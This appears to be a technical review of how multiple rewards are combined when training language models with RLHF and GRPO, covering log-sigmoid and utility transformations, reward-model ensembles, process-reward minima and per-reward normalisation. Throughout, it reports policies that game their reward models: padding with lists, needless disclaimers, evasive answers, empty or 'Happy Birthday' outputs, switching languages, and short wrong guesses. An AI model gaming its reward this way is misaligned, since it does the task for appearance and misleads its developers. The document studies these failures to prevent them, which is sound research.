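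Independence is a strong assumption, since a reader who finds a medical answer inaccurate will probably not call it helpful either. But it doesn't affect the ranking in this example. Whatever the dependence between the two judgements, the probability of being good on both counts is between 0.113 and 0.119 for the lopsided response and between 0.46 and 0.73 for the even one. The assumption matters more for close calls. For a response with centred scores of (0, 0), the formula gives 0.25, but the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

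Wang and colleagues used PPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and harmless. They compared the log-sigmoid sum with a weighted sum of the raw scores that used the best weights they tried. A response won if a larger reward model, which training never used, scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. The log-sigmoid sum produced more wins at every level of drift from the starting model, and its responses more often had similar scores on the two qualities.

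The transformation also did better in a test without training, which sampled up to 191 responses from the starting model and kept the one with the highest aggregate. This is useful evidence about compensation because the starting model had not learned to exploit either reward. In separate runs on a single reward, the transformation reduced two known shortcuts: using lists to make answers seem helpful, and advising users to see a professional to make answers seem harmless.

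None of this helps with 0/1 rewards. Suppose the curve turns 0 into l and 1 into h. A response with k successes out of two then scores 2l + (h − l)k. Neither constant affects GRPO's advantages, so they are the same as with the plain sum. If correctness and brevity were reshaped this way, the short wrong guess would still score the same as the long right answer. Using the joint probability itself as the reward, without the logarithm, would come closer to the AND rule, but it would have the same problem as that rule when joint successes are rare.

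### A transformation borrowed from economics

Economists often assume that a person's first slice of bread is worth a great deal and the thousandth almost nothing. The Inada conditions make this precise: more is always better, each addition is worth less than the last, and the value of an addition is infinite at zero and approaches zero as consumption grows. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, adapted this idea to reward signals. Their transformation has a threshold τ, a penalty factor β and a curvature γ:

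- above the threshold, ((r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ), which becomes ln(r − τ + 1) when γ = 1
- at or below the threshold, β(r − τ)

With the preferred values, β = 2, γ = 1 and τ = 0, the curve's slope is 2 for negative scores, drops to 1 just above zero, and falls to 0.2 at a score of 4. The curve is only loosely an Inada function, since its slope at low scores is constant rather than infinite. It also has no maximum with these values.

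This method transforms only the harmlessness score and adds it to the raw helpfulness score. If two responses have helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (5, −2) and (1, 1), their totals are 1 and 1.69, so the more balanced response wins here too. But if the first response's helpfulness rises from 5 to 6, its total becomes 2 and it wins instead. The transformation increases the penalty for harm, but enough helpfulness can still outweigh it.

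The experiments used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and compared each trained policy with one trained on the plain sum. A larger Gemma model judged which response was better. The win rates leave out ties.

| Change to the harmlessness score | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper below 0 and logarithmic above | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Logarithmic above 0 only | 0.88 | 0.07 |
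| Steeper below 0 only | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the full transformation, 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so the judge preferred the new policy on about 34% of prompts and the baseline on about 11%. The baseline had learned to give odd responses, such as answering a question about hot dog toppings with pleasantries and a disclaimer that it was not a doctor. The new policy suggested onions and garlic powder.

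With the logarithm alone, the policy began evading questions, which is why its helpfulness win rate fell to 0.07. This is strange, because flattening the harmlessness reward above zero should weaken the incentive to become ever more harmless.

Other runs by Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest that much of this variation has little to do with the shape of the curve. In one, they applied the formula to helpfulness instead, with γ = 0, β = 1 and τ = −3. The formula then reduces to r + 3, so the total reward is the plain sum plus a constant and the best policy is the same. This run's win rates against the plain sum were 0.75 for harmlessness and 0.52 for helpfulness, identical to the main result. They had also picked the main setting as the best of 24. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the transformation helps.

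The threshold seems to matter, but not in a predictable way. Raising τ from 0 to 5 lowered the helpfulness win rate from 0.52 to 0.09. When the penalty factor was also raised from 2 to 3, helpfulness went back up to 0.57 and harmlessness fell to 0.28, although a heavier penalty for harm should have had the opposite effect. In a workshop version with the same title and experiments, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) still describe the choice of threshold as an open question.

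### A later comparison on one reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several of these transformations in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on a single reward model, so their results concern bounds and saturation, not compensation between rewards. They propose the sigmoid of the centred score, without the logarithm. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model after one pass through the data, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

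| Reward used in training | Win rate | Mean response length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid of the centred score | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Training on the raw score gave very poor results. Clipping the score did not help, probably because the clipping limits followed the running mean and so rose with the policy's scores. In another of the paper's tests, a fixed ceiling reduced hacking, and a lower ceiling reduced it further.

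Linear rescaling did nearly as well as the sigmoid, which suggests that much of the benefit came from keeping rewards small rather than from saturation. But during a second pass through the data, the rescaled run's win rate declined, while the sigmoid run's stayed fairly steady.

Log-sigmoid was a large improvement on the raw score but left the policy slightly worse than the starting model. Fu and colleagues argue that large rewards make the critic's predictions unreliable, which destabilises PPO. Log-sigmoid has no lower limit, so large negative rewards may have contributed to the poor result. If so, the lack of a lower limit makes training less stable, even though it helps to prevent a high score on one reward from making up for a low score on another.

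The sigmoid made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate with the raw score fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 as the policy exploited the reward model. With the sigmoid, it also fell, but only to about 0.62. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the final win rate was slightly higher with the raw score (0.84) than with the sigmoid (0.81).

GRPO's standardisation may explain part of this. Suppose four responses have centred scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8. Their sigmoids all lie between 0.993 and 1, but after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are −1.6, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. GRPO still pushes the policy at full strength to raise a score that was supposed to be high enough. Once a developer adds a second signal that still varies, its differences dominate the group and the saturated signal has little influence.

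### Choosing the reference and trusting low scores

The log-sigmoid curve is nearly straight well below the reference and nearly flat well above it. If the reference is too high, the transformation has almost no effect, and if it is too low, the policy stops improving too soon. Wang and colleagues found that log-sigmoid without centring gave worse results than the raw score, and that centring without log-sigmoid made no difference.

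They chose a different reference for each quality. When training for harmlessness alone, they used variations on "I can't answer that". When training for helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. When training on both rewards, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile, because it is harder for a policy to reach a high standard on two qualities at once.

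The references also act as weights. For a response with a raw score of 2, raising the reference from 0 to 2 makes a small gain in that score worth about four times as much. A developer who switches from a weighted sum to log-sigmoids still has to decide how much each goal matters, but does so by setting the score that the policy should reach on each one.

Saturation also discards information. If people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, training on raw scores with λ = 1 makes the second about ten times more likely relative to the first, while log-sigmoid makes it only about 1% more likely. The smaller change is sensible if the reward model can't reliably distinguish the two. Fu and colleagues found that scores corresponding to a preference above roughly 80% poorly predicted how often the judge preferred the response. But if the score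 accurately measured a rare and serious danger, the flat part of the curve would give little extra reward for an improvement that the developer wanted.

The danger at low scores is that training will push the policy hardest to raise scores that the reward model has wrongly set too low. Suppose the reward model underrates a response by 3 points. If the centred score is 2 when it should be 5, the log-sigmoid reward falls by 0.12. If the score is −2 when it should be 1, the reward falls by 1.81, about 15 times as much. The Inada-inspired transformation with β = 2 goes further and doubles any error among negative scores. A harmlessness model that wrongly scores frank medical advice as dangerous would then push the policy strongly towards refusing to give it, and extra helpfulness would offset the error less than it would under a plain sum.

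## When does taking the lowest of several scores for the same quality help?

Reward models also overrate some responses, and training steers a policy towards those responses. One defence is to train several reward models to predict the same thing, such as how helpful a response is, and use the lowest score. This differs from using min to balance correctness against brevity, because here the scores all estimate the same quantity, so when they differ, at least one is wrong.

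Suppose four reward models give a useless reply −1, and a fifth gives it 4 because it contains a phrase that this model overvalues. The mean score is 0 and the lowest is −1. If the fifth model would have given −1 without the phrase, a policy trained on the mean gains one point by using it, but a policy trained on the minimum gains nothing.

### Three rules for an ensemble

A group of models that estimate the same quantity is called an ensemble. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining an ensemble's scores:

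- the mean
- the lowest score, which they call worst-case optimisation
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation

The argument for taking the lowest score is that it can't exceed the true reward as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response. Suppose each of five models independently overrates one bad response in ten. Then 41% of bad responses get too high a score from at least one model, which inflates the mean, but only one in 100,000 gets too high a score from all five.

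By the same arithmetic, min makes errors more common when models underrate responses. If each of five models independently underrates one good response in ten, min underrates 41% of the good responses. Min is also noisier than the mean when errors are equally likely in either direction. For five independent, bell-shaped errors with equal variance, averaging cuts the error variance to 20% of a single model's, but taking the lowest score cuts it only to about 45%. The lowest score is also too low on average, but by the same amount for every response, so this doesn't affect the ranking. Min is therefore better than the mean when models occasionally make large overestimates, but not when their errors are ordinary noise.

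With the variance penalty, the combined score can fall when one model's score rises, which never happens with the mean or min. For example, scores of 2, 1 and −3 with λ = 0.5 give −2.33. If the first model's score rises from 2 to 3, the result falls to −2.78, because the penalty increases by more than the mean does.

### A formula that runs from the mean to the minimum

All three rules are versions of one formula, according to Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. They treat a response's reward r as uncertain and replace it with

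effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the possible values of r and β is a positive number. For an ensemble, each model's score counts as one equally likely value.

With scores of 2, 1 and −3 and β = 1, the three exponentials are 0.14, 0.37 and 20.09. Their average is 6.86, whose logarithm is 1.93, so the effective reward is −1.93. This lies between the mean, 0, and the minimum, −3. A larger β moves the result towards the mean, and a smaller one towards the minimum.

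| β | Effective reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.24 | −0.23 |
| 1 | −1.93 | −2.33 |
| 0.1 | −2.89 | −23.33 |

The last column is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). It comes from expanding the formula in powers of 1/β and dropping everything after the variance term. The approximation is exact if the possible rewards follow a bell curve, and it is close for any ensemble when β is large. When β is small it can fall far below the lowest score, and Hahami and colleagues note that no weighting of the models could produce such a value. Their variance estimate divides by one less than the number of models, which gives a penalized score of −3.5 in this example even at β = 1. They still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, partly because a single low score can dominate the exponential formula. But with five models, the variance estimate has a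 typical error of about 71%.

The formula also describes an adversary that chooses how much weight to give each model. The adversary minimizes the weighted average score plus a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the weights are from equal. At β = 1, its best choice is to put nearly 98% of the weight on the score of −3. The weighted average is then −2.90 and the penalty is 0.97, for a total of −1.93. A higher β increases the penalty for uneven weights, so the weighted average stays closer to the plain mean.

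With K models, the effective reward is at most β ln K above the lowest score. For three models and β = 1, this limit is 1.10, however high the other two scores are. The harmonic mean is also capped, but at a multiple of the lowest score, so the cap depends on where the scale places zero. By contrast, adding a constant to every score adds the same constant to the effective reward.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a pessimistic rule. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version with the opposite signs, β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises the reward when the models' scores differ. For the same three scores it gives +1.22. The argument for the pessimistic version is that optimisation favours outputs whose rewards are overestimated, so a high score that the other models don't give is more likely to be an error after training than before. Their paper contains no training experiments.

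### Early experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues tested the rules using a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement, which let them measure the true reward. They used this model to label pairs of responses, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels. In some runs, they first flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. The five models in each ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data.

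One test used best-of-n selection, which samples n responses and returns the one with the highest score, without training the policy. With n up to 12,500 and reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final true reward over a single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores eventually led to worse responses as n grew, but taking the minimum or using the variance penalty did not.

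In reinforcement learning with PPO, taking the minimum score or penalizing variance reduced reward hacking, but preventing it also required a small penalty (coefficient 0.01) for drifting from the starting model. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. With noisy labels, disagreement among the ensemble's reward models grew about 2.5-fold during training on their mean score, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. This supports the idea that the policy trained on the mean was exploiting individual models.

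The setting favoured ensembles in one respect, because the large model that defined the true reward also produced the labels, and the noise was random. Human annotators, by contrast, might all prefer confident or long answers, and every reward model trained on their judgements could learn that preference.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference data for two of their three tasks and varied the models more. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members came from the same pretrained copy.

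Training on comparisons determines only the differences between a reward model's scores, so the lowest score might simply come from the model with the lowest zero point. Before taking the lowest score, Eisenstein and colleagues therefore gave the models a common zero by adding a small training penalty that kept the two scores in each comparison summing to roughly zero.

The table gives win rates against the starting policy for best-of-n selection with separately pretrained models. A larger reward model was the judge, and n was 64 for summaries of Reddit posts and 32 for assistant replies.

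| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Mean | Mean − standard deviation | Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 68.5% | 72.1% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| Summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.1% |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Assistant, 220M | 72.7% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.1% |
| Assistant, 770M | 75.9% | 79.2% | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Assistant, 3B | 77.9% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.2% |

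Every ensemble beat a single model, but min beat the mean only on summaries with the smallest models. Those models were probably noisy enough for large overestimates to matter. In some cases, separate pretraining helped more than the choice of rule. For example, the mean of 3B models with shared pretraining won 87.3% of summary comparisons, which was lower than even the min of separately pretrained ones.

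### Errors that every model shares

Ensembles did not stop the policy from exploiting biases that the reward models shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant on the mean score from separately pretrained reward models, the share of replies containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. In a summarization task, the summaries doubled in length. In a third task, which rewarded summaries for being consistent with the source, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers because these contained fewer details that could be wrong.

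Min might have limited the lists somewhat, because only three of the five reward models pushed a policy to the 50% level when used alone. It would have helped less with the missing numbers, which all five models encouraged. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty well for close calls but underestimate it for responses far from their training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

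Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why no rule can fix this from the scores alone. Write model i's score for a response as

r_i = q + c + u_i,

where q is the true quality, c is an error that all the models share and u_i is that model's own error. The lowest score is then q + c + min(u_i), which still contains the whole of c. The variance between models depends only on the u_i, so a response that fools every model equally incurs no penalty. If q were one point lower and c one point higher, every score would be the same. Detecting the shared error therefore requires an outside check, such as a known correct answer.

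Averaging also reduces error less when judges share errors. In one test by Afrin and Shihab, averaging four judges reduced the error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent judges would have. In another, five judges each scored 32 answers per problem from a small model on GSM8K. Choosing the answer whose lowest score was highest gave a correct answer to 13 of 120 problems, as did penalizing disagreement between judges. Using the mean gave 12, a difference too small to show which rule is better. Some methods still assume independent errors. For example, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) takes the minimum over several learned rewards and treats each as an independent estimate of the truth.

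A penalty for unfamiliar responses can catch some errors that disagreement misses. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtracted its prediction error from the reward. In best-of-512 selection on GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks that the network had not trained on, it raised accuracy from 1.7% to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and selecting the most familiar response reached 22.1%. When a reward model is that unreliable, discarding its scores may work better than adding a penalty to them.

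### The weakest step in a chain of reasoning

Min can also combine scores for the successive steps of one solution. A process reward model scores each step, so it can show where a solution goes wrong. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that process reward models are often better than whole-response models for selecting among finished solutions. The advantage of process reward models in reinforcement learning is less clear, and policies can hack them severely.

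Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, traced much of this hacking to adding up step scores. Researchers who select among finished solutions usually judge each by its lowest step score, but reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step onwards. They instead give the lowest score to every step up to and including the worst one, and 0 to later steps. The invented scores below show the difference.

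| Step | Score | Credit under sum | Credit under min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline a plan | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Choose a formula | 0.7 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Restate the goal | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Calculate wrongly | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| State the wrong answer | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

The sum reinforces planning and discourages calculating. A policy could raise its total from 1.6 to 2.4 by stopping after the third step, and raise it further by adding more planning steps. Under min, adding well-scored steps can never raise the total, because the worst step determines it. Min suits mathematics because one wrong step usually ruins the solution.

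In practice, Cheng and colleagues used a smooth version of the minimum, a weighted sum in which each score r has a weight proportional to exp(−r/T). These are the adversary's weights from the formula of Hahami and colleagues, with T in place of β, but the sum leaves out the adversary's penalty. For scores of 2, 1 and −3 with T = 1, the sum is −2.90, while the formula of Hahami and colleagues gives −1.93.

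They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both forms. Training on the sum collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Training on the smooth min without checking final answers reached 49.3% at the best saved version, compared with 48.3% for training only on whether the final answer was correct. Combining the smooth min with answer checks on a tenth of the problems reached 53.3%, but nearly all of its lead over answer-only training came from nine extra correct answers on one 40-problem test.

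The amount of smoothing may matter too. On Qwen2.5-7B, T = 0.1 averaged 45.6%, while a stricter setting (0.01) and a looser one (1) both averaged 42.8%. The best setting is uncertain because these averages include two small tests on which a few answers noticeably change the score. Cheng and colleagues didn't compare min with averaging the step scores, which would also keep the total from growing with the number of steps.

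Min delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. At training step 270, the policy trained only on step scores began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model scores each step without using later steps, so it gave these responses high scores even though no solution followed. Min makes this worse because removing steps can never lower the minimum. In the table, the first three steps alone have a minimum of 0.7, while the full attempt has −0.6. Min therefore discourages padding but can reward stopping early unless another signal requires a finished answer.

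The answer checks supplied that signal, but they also had weaknesses. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a combined run on Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365, just after long, repetitive responses began to pass the answer check. Neither the checker nor the process reward model marked the repetition as a fault.

### From estimates to goals

The argument for trusting the lowest score assumes that all the scores estimate one true value, which the higher ones might overstate. Correctness and brevity are different qualities, so if a proof scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.2 for brevity, the low score is no reason to doubt the high one. The proof may need to be long to be correct, and a policy trained on min would learn to shorten it even if that made it less correct.

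The argument does apply when a low score on one signal is evidence that the score on another is too high. For example, an answer that cites a document may get a high score for accuracy from a reward model and a low score from a program that checks whether the document supports the answer. The low score then suggests that the reward model has overrated the answer. Similarly, in Self-Harmony, a low score for an answer under one wording of a question is evidence against a high score under the other wording.

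Taking the minimum can also make sense for separate goals if failing any one of them makes the result useless, as with the steps of a proof or the requirements for a drug. This applies even if every measurement is perfect.

A developer can tell these cases apart by assuming the low score is correct and asking whether the response is still acceptable. If a low helpfulness estimate is correct, the response is unhelpful and the higher estimates were wrong. If a low brevity score is correct, the response is long but may still be the best one available.

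When a developer has several reward models for each of several goals, taking the lowest of all the scores would treat disagreement about one goal the same way as a tradeoff between goals. Suppose three models rate a reply's helpfulness at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and an exact token count gives it 0.2 for brevity. The overall minimum is 0.2, so the policy would gain nothing from raising the 0.3 for helpfulness. If the developer first combines the three helpfulness scores cautiously, for example by taking the lowest, and then decides how much brevity should count against the result, the policy still has an incentive to be more clearly helpful.

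## How does normalisation during training change what an aggregate rewards?

GRPO trains on advantages, which compare each response's aggregate reward with those of the others in its group. If the developer merges the rewards into one number first, normalisation can't change which response in a group ranks highest. It does change how strongly each group affects the policy update, which can undo the developer's chosen weights.

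### A gap of any size counts the same

Suppose two responses in a group of eight earn the same reward and the other six all earn a lower one. If the gap is 1, the top two rewards are 0.75 above the mean and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each of those responses gets an advantage of 1.73. If the gap is 0.1, the distance from the mean and the standard deviation are both ten times smaller, so the advantage is still 1.73. In general, when K of n responses earn the higher of two rewards, each of them gets an advantage of √((n − K)/K), regardless of the gap.

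Li and colleagues tested this by training on the log-sigmoids of their 0/1 rewards, which add up to a shifted and rescaled version of the plain sum. On the two smaller Qwen models, all four mathematics runs finished within 0.01 of the accuracy reached with the plain sum.

Small penalties can have large effects for the same reason. *ViRA* (2026) considers visual agents that receive a small penalty for each extra zoom into an image. If all twelve responses in a group are right but one uses an extra zoom, that one gets an advantage of −3.32, however small the penalty. A wrong answer in a group where half the answers are right gets −1. Training therefore discourages the right answer with the extra zoom more than three times as strongly as the wrong answer.

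Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies noise. When a reward model scores several equally good responses, most of the differences between their scores are errors, and GRPO scales them up to advantages as large as those from real differences in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that dropping the division improved both quality and diversity with a noisy reward model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and exact.

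### Why a small weight can vanish

A developer who cares mostly about correctness might give it a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1. The table shows the advantages in two groups of eight answers. The first contains two long correct answers, two short wrong ones and four long wrong ones. The second contains two short wrong answers and six long wrong ones.

| Response | Advantage in the first group | Advantage in the second group |
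|---|---|---|
| Long, right | +1.72 | none in group |
| Short, wrong | −0.40 | +1.73 |
| Long, wrong | −0.66 | −0.58 |

In the first group, the weights work as intended, and GRPO discourages the guesses. In the second, no response earned the correctness reward, so the rewards differ only in brevity. GRPO reinforces these guesses as strongly as it reinforced the right answers in the first group, and would do so even with a brevity weight of 0.001.

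*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that receive a small bonus based on their own predictions. When every attempt in a group fails and the bonus accounts for most of the remaining variation, the bonus's coefficient cancels out of the advantage.

Groups like this are common on hard problems. Before training, Qwen3-4B solved only 7.6% of the test problems at least once in four attempts, so most of its early groups probably contained no right answer.

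Li and colleagues calculated how much larger the correctness weight has to be than the brevity weight in their two-action model, where guessing earns the brevity reward and reasoning earns the correctness reward with success rate ρ. Reasoning has the higher average reward when the ratio of the correctness weight to the brevity weight exceeds 1/ρ. This is also the exact threshold for Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The last column gives the threshold for ordinary GRPO, assuming a 10% chance of joint success and a policy that initially reasons 45% of the time and guesses 5% of the time.

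| Success rate ρ | Threshold from average reward, 1/ρ | Threshold under GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 |

The threshold under GRPO also depends on where the policy starts. Li and colleagues repeated the calculation for rewards that no response can satisfy together. At ρ = 0.5, a policy that starts at 85% reasoning keeps reasoning if brevity has up to 52% of the weight of correctness. A policy that starts at 60% guessing ends up reasoning only if brevity has less than 29%. At ρ = 0.3, the second policy ends up guessing even if brevity has a thousandth of the weight of correctness, and at ρ = 0.2 the first one does too.

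When reasoning is reliable, the same effect protects it. At ρ = 0.9, any brevity weight below the correctness weight is safe in this calculation. This holds even with a brevity weight of 0.95 and a correctness weight of 1, although guessing then has the higher average reward. A single guess among seven right answers earns only slightly less reward than they do, but GRPO gives it an advantage of −2.65.

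A training set usually mixes easy and hard problems, and the developer sets one weight for all of them. A habit of guessing can spread from the hard problems to the easy ones, so a weight that is safe on most problems may still be unsafe for the whole run.

### Smaller weights in real training

Li and colleagues trained both Qwen models with the 0.9 and 0.1 weights. The table gives accuracy on a single attempt, and its last column shows how often the policy earned the auxiliary reward.

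| Model | Auxiliary reward | Correctness only | Equal weights | 0.9 and 0.1 | Auxiliary reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Under 200 tokens | 0.310 | 0.119 | 0.155 | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Negative answer | 0.310 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Under 200 tokens | 0.503 | 0.207 | 0.200 | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | Negative answer | 0.503 | 0.034 | 0.492 | 4.1% |

The smaller weight preserved correctness in one case but not in the other three. A ratio of 9 is well above 3.9, so the failures suggest that many of the training problems had success rates far below 0.3.

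It isn't clear why the larger model resisted the reward for negative answers. Only 0.5% of its responses were negative before training, so it may have learned to solve many problems before it produced enough negative answers for GRPO to reinforce. But negative answers were nearly as rare in the smaller model, which collapsed. The smaller model also learned to solve fewer problems, so it would have had more groups with no right answer.

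On the smaller model, Li and colleagues also tried weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on negative answers. A smaller weight delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost entirely negative answers and an accuracy of 0.02 to 0.03.

### The signal that varies most dominates a sum

Although the scale of the total doesn't matter, the scale of each reward relative to the others does. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how closely GRPO's advantage follows each reward in a sum. For uncorrelated rewards and a large group, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

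σ_i / σ,

where σ_i is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is the standard deviation of the sum. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the sum's is √26, or about 5.1. The advantage then has a correlation of 0.98 with the second reward and only 0.20 with the first. A developer who took two reward models off the shelf and added their scores would in effect be training on one of them.

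A reward's influence on the aggregate depends on how much it varies within a group, not on its maximum. A 0/1 reward that half the responses earn has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that 2% earn has a standard deviation of 0.14. The balance between two rewards therefore shifts during training as the share of responses earning each one changes, even if the developer never changes the weights.

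*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out a further problem with rewards that move in opposite directions. If every response earns 1 for either correctness or brevity but never both, every total is 1 and the standard deviation is zero. Any small third reward then determines all the advantages, even if it is mostly noise.

Ichihara and colleagues' remedy, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward separately within the group and adds the results:

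advantage = Σ (reward i − its group mean) / its group standard deviation.

MO-GRPO takes each reward's zero and unit from the group of sampled responses, so two uncorrelated rewards each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their original scales. Adding a constant to one reward or changing its unit makes no difference, which isn't true of any power mean when the rewards have separate zeros and units. However, the ranking of two responses can depend on the other responses sampled with them.

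Ichihara and colleagues first tested MO-GRPO on a choice among 50 actions with three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of roughly 10, 1 and 0.1. MO-GRPO found good actions faster than GRPO, which learned slowly or not at all from the two less noisy rewards. But the same action was best on average for all three rewards, so the test measured how well each method handles noise rather than how it resolves conflicts between rewards.

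Their translation experiments did involve conflicting rewards. They trained three small models to translate English into readable Japanese, adding an accuracy score to a readability score, and trained two of them on a similar task in Chinese. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred each trained model's translations to those of the untrained model.

| Language and model | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
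|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 66.0% | 68.4% | 76.8% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 53.0% | 69.6% | 88.8% |
| Japanese, Llama | 35.6% | 42.6% | 68.8% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 53.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% |
| Chinese, Llama | 33.2% | 28.3% | 71.7% |

The readability score varied more than the accuracy score, and GRPO optimised for it. Llama learned to answer in simple English, which contains no difficult Japanese words and scored 0.99 for readability in one example. On the Chinese task, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese after GRPO, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

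Some of these gains are hard to interpret. Qwen's Japanese translations won 88.8% of comparisons even though neither of its training scores had moved by more than 0.01. Much of the damage came from a flaw in the readability score. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, GRPO won 71.5% of the Chinese comparisons with Llama and MO-GRPO won 74.0%.

Another run normalised each score with a fixed mean and variance, measured once on older data. This also prevented reward hacking and did almost as well as MO-GRPO, so the main benefit seems to come from putting the rewards on comparable scales rather than from recomputing the scales for every group.

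Models can also learn very little when conflicting rewards have equal influence. Ichihara and colleagues trained Qwen with a reward model that tends to prefer long answers and a reward for matching a reference length. Under MO-GRPO, the reward-model score went from 5.55 to 5.51 and the length score from 0.42 to 0.44. They consider staying close to the starting model right when both goals matter, but this result would be of little use to a developer who wanted to improve either score.

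### Keeping different reward combinations apart

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed nearly the same algorithm for a different reason. When one of two responses earns nothing, GRPO gives the pair the same advantages whether the other response earns one reward or both. Liu and colleagues argue that earning both should produce a stronger signal. GDPO, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, also standardises each reward separately before adding them, which makes the advantages twice as large when the other response earns both. It then rescales all the advantages in the training batch together, so that they don't grow as the developer adds rewards. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, shows that separate normalisation can generally also distinguish responses whose graded rewards have the same weighted sum.

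The table shows what this changes for the four responses to the remainder question. It leaves out the batch rescaling, which multiplies every advantage by the same factor.

| Response | Correctness, standardised | Brevity, standardised | Separate normalisation | GRPO on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, right | +1.73 | −1 | +0.73 | +0.58 |
| Long, wrong | −0.58 | −1 | −1.58 | −1.73 |
| Short, wrong | −0.58 | +1 | +0.42 | +0.58 |
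| Short, wrong | −0.58 | +1 | +0.42 | +0.58 |

The right answer now has a higher advantage than the guesses, but only because correctness was rarer than brevity in this group. If two responses had been long and right, one long and wrong, and one short and wrong, the advantages would have swapped, with +0.73 for the guess and +0.42 for each right answer. Separate normalisation can distinguish the two kinds of success, but it favours the rarer one, regardless of which matters more.

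Sometimes the sum of the standardised rewards is the same for every response. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, and they expect non-zero advantages. With equal weights, however, the two sets of standardised rewards are opposites and add up to zero. Li and colleagues prove that this happens in any group where every response earns exactly one of two rewards.

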